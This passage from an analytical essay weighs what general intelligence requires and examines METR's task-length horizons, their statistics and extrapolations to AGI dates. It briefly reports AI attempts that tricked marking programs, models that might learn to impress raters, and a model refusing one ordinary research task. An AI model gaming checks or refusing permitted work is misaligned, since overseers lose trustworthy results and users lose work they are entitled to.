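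General intelligence may not require the ability to form new lasting memories. In 1953, surgeons removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. His IQ stayed above average, and he could still hold a conversation and solve unfamiliar puzzles, so it would be odd to say that he had lost his general intelligence. He even got better at tracing a star in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. But he couldn't have qualified as an electrician, and trades that take months to learn are a significant part of what people can do. AI systems therefore seem to need continual learning for anything that takes longer to learn than their context windows and notes can cover.

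Better notes could close much of the gap, but nobody knows how much would remain. One test would be to give a system and some human newcomers the same unfamiliar job for six months, without the developer retraining the system. If the system improved about as much as the newcomers and kept its old skills, it wouldn't matter whether the improvement was in its notes or its weights. If it stopped improving after three weeks while the newcomers continued to improve, the sceptics would be right about this gap.

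### Learning from little experience

AlphaStar also needed an enormous amount of practice. It couldn't learn StarCraft II from scratch by trial and error, so it first imitated 971,000 games between humans. Then it played against versions of itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Yarrow compares this with a deliberately absurd hypothetical, a 35-year-old professional who has played 16 hours a day since birth. That is about 23 years of practice, so even this person would have learned the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar.

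Yarrow argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, and that more computing power can't make up for slow learning. Many skills have no large record to learn from. Few transcripts of psychotherapy exist, because of privacy, and some obscure factory tools may not appear in any video. Training by trial and error also takes a lot of energy. Yarrow cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that repeating the increase developers have already made in this kind of training for language models would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

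The 2,500 figure compares AlphaStar's whole education with a small part of the human's. A professional player came to StarCraft already able to see, count, plan and guess what an opponent was up to, and had evolution to thank for some of that. AlphaStar began with almost nothing. It also spent all its training on a single game, whereas a language model can reuse its training for everything it does later. If T is the experience that goes into training, n is the number of skills that the training supports, and m is the extra experience needed for each new skill, then

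experience per skill = T / n + m

If training takes 100,000 years' worth of experience (T) and each new skill then takes an hour (m), a system with one skill needs about 100,000 years of experience per skill, and a system with a million skills needs about five weeks per skill. How fast the trained system will learn its next skill depends only on m.

The evidence on m has changed since Yarrow wrote in November 2025. Astra solved unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than people typically need. In TasteVal, the best model got more out of each hour of experiments than human experts did. Both systems had to learn during the task, and they did so from less experience than people used.

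Neither result covers psychotherapy or the obscure factory tool. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks with no solutions online, but the tasks were in machine learning, which is about as well covered in a language model's training data as any subject. So the reply shows that slow training can produce a fast learner, but not that the fast learning extends to subjects with little training data.

Joscha Bach objects to the computing power that language models use as well as to how much they read. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than we are and wouldn't need vast amounts of computing for even the simplest query. His point about reading is easy to confirm. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or perhaps 11 trillion words. Someone who reads and hears 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20, which is 50,000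 times less. (The comparison leaves out everything that person saw and touched.)

His point about computing mostly concerns cost, since a mind could be slow and use a lot of power and still be general. Even then, AI isn't always expensive compared with human work. In TasteVal, an average run cost $282 for the best model, including computing, and $9,123 for a human expert.

By Bakshi's test, a small m is part of general intelligence, because a system that needed 60,000 years of practice for each new skill would never acquire many. A small T is not part of it, because if it were, our evolution would count against our own general intelligence. More training has already reduced m in some fields, but no one knows whether it will do so where data is scarce.

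Yarrow's hundred-game match would make a good test, preferably in a strategy game released after the system's training ended. The system and some human newcomers would get the same number of practice games, then play each other for a month, and all of them could study their opponents. If the system's win rate held up, it would be hard to maintain that its skills are frozen.

### The physical world

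Yann LeCun makes a similar argument about driving. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. By January 2020, the driverless-taxi company Waymo's cars had covered 20 million miles on public roads, over 30,000 times as much. LeCun was still using cars and robots as examples in this argument in July 2026.

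Later that year, Waymo opened a taxi service with no human drivers to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. Since machines can drive, LeCun's argument has to be about how they learn and how well the skill transfers to new conditions. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a van in Oslo and cope with the snow. The objection to the AlphaStar comparison applies here too, because the teenager has had 16 years of practice at seeing and moving.

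LeCun thinks that machines need to learn how the world behaves, largely by watching it, and that text is a poor substitute. Video is harder to learn from than text, though, because the possible next frames are too numerous to list, while the possible next words are limited. LeCun proposes having the network predict a summary of what comes next (for example, that a cup will fall) and ignore the exact pixels.

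Yarrow wrote in November 2025 that AI models can't learn from video, at least not in anything like the way they learn from text. The first part of that claim seems too strong, because V-JEPA 2, a system that LeCun's group at Meta had published that June, learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else, which is worse than a toddler would do but required little robot data.

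In 2025 Physical Intelligence showed robots controlled by its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though not reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra's first place at planning a robot's actions adds little to this evidence, since a system can plan how to pick up an egg without being able to do it. Rodney Brooks's requirement of a six-year-old's manual dexterity still looks sensible for anyone whose definition of AGI includes physical work.

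General intelligence doesn't require working hands, since someone paralysed from the neck down still has it. Understanding the physical world is a more plausible requirement. Bakshi includes "symbol grounding", the connection between the symbols inside a model and something besides other symbols, and points out that people build their concepts by sensing and moving. But by Bakshi's own test, someone would still have to show that a system can't get concepts any other way.

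Two experiments would distinguish a lack of physical skill from a lack of understanding. In the first, a system and human novices would each get 20 hours to learn to drive an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a forklift, and then face hazards they hadn't practised. In the second, the system would watch through a camera and talk a novice through repairing an unfamiliar pump. A system that failed the first and passed the second would lack a human-like skill, but I expect most people would still call it intelligent.

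### Judgement without quick feedback

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. It works best on tasks where a computer can check the result immediately, such as writing formal proofs or code that has tests. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good, and the answer may never be clear.

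METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested models' judgement on open-ended tasks for Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published on 20 November. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. In another test, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short.

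Zero useful designs is a striking result, but its strength as evidence depends on how often people's designs are useful. If one human design in five were useful, a batch of ten would contain no useful designs about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). The judges should also see human and AI designs mixed together, without knowing which is which.

Other tests gave similar results. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, sets for its own employees.

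*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI can judge research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which leaves 92 pairs of proposals, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

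With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on that 60% is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done barely better than chance. The answer key was also based on the researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to check them. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

TasteVal compares judgements with results. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal tests the last two abilities on eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment but never writes code. A second AI, the same one in every run, carries out the experiment and reports back, and the model then designs the next one. This repeats until the model has used 40 hours on one high-end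 chip or five days have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts from places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, who worked under the same conditions. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main score compares how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's hours ÷ model's hours

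The multiplier is 2 if the expert took 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison understates the model's relative performance in one respect, because it sets the average of the model's runs against the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task from every comparison barely changed its score.

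The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The speed at which the leading models reach good results is also improving much faster than the quality of their final results. Their multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

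The results of TasteVal and METR's November tests can both be right, because every TasteVal task gives the model a score to improve, so the model doesn't need to decide what counts as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With four tasks, either drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the drops are roughly what one would expect if models were good at pursuing a goal and worse at working out which goal to pursue.

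General intelligence includes some form of judgement, because most problems in life have no scoring function. But hardly anyone could design a useful AI evaluation or pick the better of two safety proposals, so failing at these tasks shows that a model is below expert level, not that it lacks general intelligence. A sceptic who wants to show the latter should test ordinary judgement, such as whether to trust a builder's quote or when to give up on a plan.

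More training could help models choose better research projects if developers collected enough human ratings to use as rewards, though a model might learn to impress the raters instead. Rewards based on real outcomes would be better but slow to collect. The decisive experiment would also be slow. Models and experienced researchers would each choose projects, other people would carry out all of them without knowing who had chosen which, and a panel would compare the results two years later.

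### Originality

Ben Goertzel finds no creative spark in Astra and told Musser that it did nothing for him that he couldn't have done himself. Yarrow had gone further in November 2025, asking why language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field.

Yarrow's version is no longer tenable. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. One consequence concerns splitting a group of people in two to separate as many pairs of friends as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split. The proof implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a long list of problems that look hard can all be solved quickly.

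Proofs like this usually depend on a construction, a recipe for turning a problem known to be hard into the new one. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, said that the proof's construction is completely new. This directly answers Yarrow's question, and Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years, so she was well placed to recognise a reworked old idea.

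The Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but it is weaker evidence of originality because people dispute where the method came from. Live Science reported in September that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Goertzel's doubt is harder to refute because he was describing what Astra did for him, and a proof from OpenAI doesn't show that the product he used could have found it. Day-to-day work may also look less inventive than the famous results. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined published parts, and some changed at least one part. None of these submissions, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, contained a part that was new to the literature.

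The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% changed a published part. Forty hours of computing may not be enough for a new idea, or good results on these tasks may not require one. Either way, the absence of inventions in TasteVal doesn't distinguish the models from people.

The proofs do not show whether AI can choose which problems are worth working on. Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture, and mathematicians had made it famous long before any AI worked on it. Finding a new construction for a given goal is original by any normal standard, but noticing that a question is worth asking also takes something close to the judgement that METR's models lacked when they designed evaluations.

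General intelligence can't require originality at this level because, as with the Einstein test, hardly anyone would pass. Everyday originality, such as fixing a leaking tap with a bicycle tube, is a better candidate, and it is just solving an unfamiliar problem. Systems built on language models have now invented proofs, so there is little sign that this needs a new AI method, though choosing good questions might.

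Goertzel could turn his claim about the creative spark into a testable prediction. A system would be given a field but no specific problem, and its questions and concepts would be published under a pseudonym alongside those of human researchers. If specialists who didn't know the source took up the system's questions as often as their colleagues' questions, it would be hard to say what creative spark the system lacked.

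## Reading the trend in task length

Predicting when AGI will arrive requires knowing how fast AI systems are improving, as well as what they currently lack. The most widely cited measure of that speed is METR's time horizon, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced in a March 2025 paper. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, such as 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, and people who expect AGI soon often extend the trend line into the future. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the New York Times has compared the chart to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of components on a computer chip.

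### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. For most of 2026 it used a set of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks,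 often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure for those.

Next, the AI attempts each task several times, in a harness that gives it tools. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for attempts in which the AI tricked the marking program instead of doing the work.

METR then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in terms of logarithms, but it is equivalent to

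p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Tasks that belong to a large family of similar tasks count for less, so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't dominate the result.

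Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 50% at eight-hour tasks and 20% at 64-hour tasks. The curve with h = 8 hours and β = 2/3 fits these results exactly:

| Human time (t) | (t / 8)^(2/3) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 1/16 | 94% |
| 1 hour | 1/4 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 4 | 20% |

Each time the task gets eight times longer, the odds of success fall by a factor of four. The horizon for any other success rate comes from turning the formula round:

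horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, this gives a horizon of 8 × (1/4)^1.5, or one hour, compared with the example model's 50% horizon of eight hours. Real gaps are about this large. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon are the time a human would need, and AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

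A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success varies widely among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours in METR's original measurements. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. So something besides length also affects how hard a task is for an AI.

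### From seven months to 3.6

The 2025 paper found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the estimates using 228 tasks, up from 170. METR had added 73 tasks and removed 15, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
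|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
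| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The first five rows come from the January update. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models, and the correction cut some of them by 20%. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The entry for Astra comes from METR's update of 20 November, which used a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes the Astra result from a report by The Information.

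Any two horizons give a doubling time:

doubling time = time between releases ÷ log₂(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

Opus 4.5's horizon was about 91 times GPT-4's, which is 6.5 doublings. They took 32 months, or about five months each. METR fits a line through all the models that set a record when they came out, which uses more of the data. The slope depends on where the line starts:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
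|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed task length doubling about every four months, but the 2025 paper's figure was seven months. The table shows that each rate is correct for its own period, and that the four-month rate fits models released since 2023 on the January 2026 tasks.

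Faisal gives the doubling time in the November update as about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is nearly twice as fast as the seven-month doubling since 2019, but slower than the 89 days METR had already found for models released since 2024. So the change from seven months to 3.6 doesn't mean that progress suddenly doubled in speed in November, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

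Changing the tasks also changed the trend. The January set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Because the earlier estimates fell and the later one rose, the trend became steeper, although the models had not improved. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6 was measured, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. If "about a work week" means 40 hours, the result was close to the top of the forecast range with a month of the year left.

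The seven-month doubling time gave a less accurate forecast than Cotra's. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, it implies a horizon of about 13 hours by Astra's release nine months later. A doubling every 3.6 months implies about 30 hours, which is much closer to a work week. The starting and finishing figures are both uncertain, but using the slower rate for the next few years assumes that progress will slow from its recent speed.

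### Extending the line to a month and a year

Extending the trend takes two steps:

doublings needed = log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

time needed = doublings needed × doubling time

With 40 hours as the starting point, the results are:

| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | log₂(167 / 40) = 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
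| A working year (2,000 hours) | log₂(2,000 / 40) = 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

METR plots models by release date, so these months run from Astra's release in September 2026. A month-long horizon would come in about April 2027 at the faster rate and November 2027 at the slower one. A year-long horizon would come in about May 2028 or around the end of 2029, respectively. The 2025 paper's extrapolation put the month-long horizon in 2030.

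The arithmetic is easy, but it relies on a lot of assumptions:

- Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, though the reports say only "about a work week".
- The doubling time stays at 3.6 months, or at seven, for the whole period.
- A 50% success rate is good enough.
- METR or someone else can find tasks that take people 167 or 2,000 hours, resemble the shorter ones and have results that a program can check.
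- Extra human time makes those tasks harder for AI at the same rate as before.
- Developers keep releasing their best models often enough for the record to follow the line.
- A working month is 167 hours and a working year is 2,000.

An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the projected dates. If Astra's horizon were actually 20 or 80 hours, every date would move by one doubling, which is 3.6 months at the faster rate. But the uncertainty can be larger than one doubling. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at that rate.

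Reliability makes a bigger difference. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same is true of Astra, its 80% horizon is only about four hours. For anyone who needs that success rate, all four dates would then move back by about 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

The doubling time could also shrink or grow instead of staying fixed. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a year-long horizon would arrive after about 16 months, and if each took 10% more, after about 26 months. These differ only moderately from the 20 months in the table, so it might take quite a while to tell the three patterns apart from the data.

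Further out, the projection depends heavily on whether the doubling time is shrinking. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would take 3.6 / 0.1, or 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. It would never become infinite if the doubling time stayed fixed or grew.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, since it could do tasks of any length that people can do. In that case, the doublings must eventually speed up, but there is little data on how much. Kwa points out that a published forecasting model from the AI Futures project can put the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on the size of the speed-up alone.

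### Uncertain horizons, steadier doubling times

Most of the uncertainty in a horizon comes from the choice of tasks. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and they also differ in subject and messiness. The kind of task that happens to be common at a given length therefore strongly influences the estimate.

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle have trained on them. When METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons fell much less. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks in which the AI has to improve a program's performance. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and the model does seem to be especially good at that kind of work.

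The shape of the curve can also affect the estimates in strange ways. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results were better. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and with no tasks over 30 hours, there was little data to correct an overestimate. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and some doubled the 80% horizon.

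The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. As a result, the tasks with the longest listed times are probably shorter than they look. A task listed at 25 hours may well be a 15-hour task that the tester did slowly. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

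METR also leaves out human attempts that failed, which pushes horizons the other way. Someone who gives up after six hours has provided some evidence that the task takes longer than that. Kwa says METR excludes these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

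Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all task lengths by the same factor cancels out. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, GPT-4's horizon is seven minutes and Opus 4.5's is nearly 11 hours, but the ratio between them is still 91.

An error that affects only the long tasks wouldn't cancel out, and the long tasks have the worst data. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks, Opus 4.5's horizon could fall by up to half while GPT-4's stays the same. That would remove at most one of the 6.5 doublings between them and raise the average doubling time from about five months to nearly six. ErnestScribbler identified a possible error in the opposite direction, which only METR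 has the data to check. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, those tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

By 2026 the tasks were also becoming too easy for the models. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR couldn't put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities even with its hardest software tasks, although the results were consistent with the model being roughly on trend. The November update added longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in its title that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

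### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

Extending the line also requires human time to be a good measure of difficulty for an AI. METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Their basic equation is

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

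where α is the AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula forces f to be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, provided that longer tasks never became easier on average.

They found that f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks within that range are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The horizon can grow faster across the flat range without AI's ability improving any faster.

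The bent curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight one on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, which had horizons of two to 15 minutes. The two curves almost coincide for the strongest systems, so using the bent curve barely changes the horizons that matter for forecasts.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They calculated each system's ability, α, on a scale that doesn't use hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of which systems are better at these tasks, and by how much, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

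The result is more of a problem for extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian's data stops at 30 hours, and they see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to continue the straight line. If there is another flat stretch between 40 and 167 hours, one new model could cross it and appear to gain several months of progress at once. If the line is unusually steep in that range, the same progress in ability would look like a slowdown. Repeating this analysis on the longer November tasks would show whether the line stays straight past the old limit.

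### Software tasks and newcomers

In 2025 METR applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed enormously between kinds of work. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years at the faster rate. The figures are old for this field, and Astra is much better at using a computer than the models of 2025. Kwa estimated that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

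In some fields the method hardly works. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should reflect how many hours it takes, and whether a model succeeded. METR found only a weak link between how long video-understanding tasks take people and whether AI succeeds at them. Where the link is weak or absent, fitting a curve still produces a figure in hours, but that figure means very little.

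Even within one field, a horizon depends on the test used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It concludes that the resulting horizons are summaries specific to the benchmark, because they depend on which humans set the times and which problems are in the collection. So "Astra has a 40-hour horizon" is incomplete without naming the test, just as a car's range is incomplete without a speed or type of road.

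The humans in METR's tests also know nothing about the project when they start. Suppose a newly hired contractor takes two hours to fix a fault in a company's software, because they have to read the code first. Someone who has maintained that software for years might fix it in 20 minutes. An AI that can only just manage this task has matched two hours of the contractor's work but only 20 minutes of the maintainer's. METR therefore compares its horizons with what a new employee or freelancer could do.

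METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and involve no colleagues. AI systems did worse on the messier tasks in the 2025 paper. They also did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked part of it. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest.

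High reliability is harder to measure. Some work is worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks flawed. METR's entire 2026 set had fewer tasks than this would require at a single length.

### Why no point on the curve is AGI

For self-contained software, machine-learning and security tasks that a program can mark, the curve is strong evidence of fast and sustained progress. In 2023 the best models could complete tasks of a few minutes half the time, and in late 2026 they can complete tasks of about a week at the same rate. None of the statistical criticisms comes close to explaining a change that large. A doubling time of roughly three to five months fits the last few years better than one of seven months, and there was no sign of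 a slowdown by November.

The trend in task length counts against the view that language models lose track of what they are doing on tasks that would take a person more than an hour or so. Someone who held that view would have expected the curve to level off in 2025, and it didn't. A week-long task requires keeping track of what has failed, recovering from mistakes and changing plans, at least when the instructions are clear.

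METR's trend measures the length of tasks, but general intelligence also requires breadth. An adult who has never written a program would fail almost all of METR's tasks that take experts more than a few minutes. Whether that person's horizon were a few seconds or five minutes, it would be far shorter than Opus 4.5's was at the start of 2026, yet nobody would conclude that the person lacks general intelligence. A system could also reach a 2,000-hour horizon on software and still be unable to learn a job in a kitchen or a courtroom.

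For the same reason, a month or a year is an arbitrary place to draw the line. These units are convenient for planning human work, but nothing in the method implies that a system becomes more general when it passes one. The measure also becomes ambiguous at that length, because most projects that take people months involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the job entirely alone. The question had no right answer because none of METR's earlier tasks involved interacting with other people.

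An infinite horizon doesn't work as a threshold either, though it looks more natural. METR bases a task's length on the time taken by people who complete it. Most people would fail more than half of the hardest year-long projects that someone has completed, so even a very capable person has a finite horizon by this measure. A system could match that person at everything and still have a finite horizon. An infinite horizon on software alone would be a remarkable achievement, but software is only one broad field, so it would still fall short of "any skill a human can".

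To estimate a date for AGI from the curve, a forecaster also needs a definition of AGI, a reason to think that progress on METR's tasks carries over to the other things the definition requires, and an estimate of how long that takes. Two people can accept every point on METR's chart and still disagree by decades because they differ on these three inputs.

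## Checking benchmark trends against real work

AI systems can now complete week-long software tasks about half the time, yet people still do most hour-long office tasks themselves. Epoch AI described the same puzzle in *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* in 2025, when the best AI systems could complete METR's tasks of about an hour half the time. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, and chatbots could already write fluent ones faster than any human, but billions of people still wrote their own.

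### Why skill on benchmarks may not carry over

A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that a similar analysis of chess would have given early 1990s computers horizons of hours or days, though none of them could have done a day's office work. Even within computer work, time horizons varied widely in 2025. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, people typically took under two minutes per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, compared with a little over 40% for the best AI.

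A model's time horizon also depends on the success rate required. The model with a one-hour horizon at 50% success had a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80%, and extending its curve to 99% gave a horizon of less than a minute. METR's human testers also failed about half of the hour-long tasks, but this was partly because some lacked the necessary expertise and because the pay scheme rewarded giving up early.

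Epoch AI's third reason was missing context. To answer an email about a possible job, an AI needs to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free to talk. Access to their calendar would show when they are free. Following up on a conversation in a corridor is harder, because someone would have to record it, and colleagues may object.

Benchmarks mostly avoid these difficulties, since each task comes with instructions and files. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks also favour results that are easy to mark. At work, someone who is asked for "something useful on chip exports" has to decide what would be useful, and an expert may need hours to check the result. Reinforcement learning also favours tasks that are easy to check.

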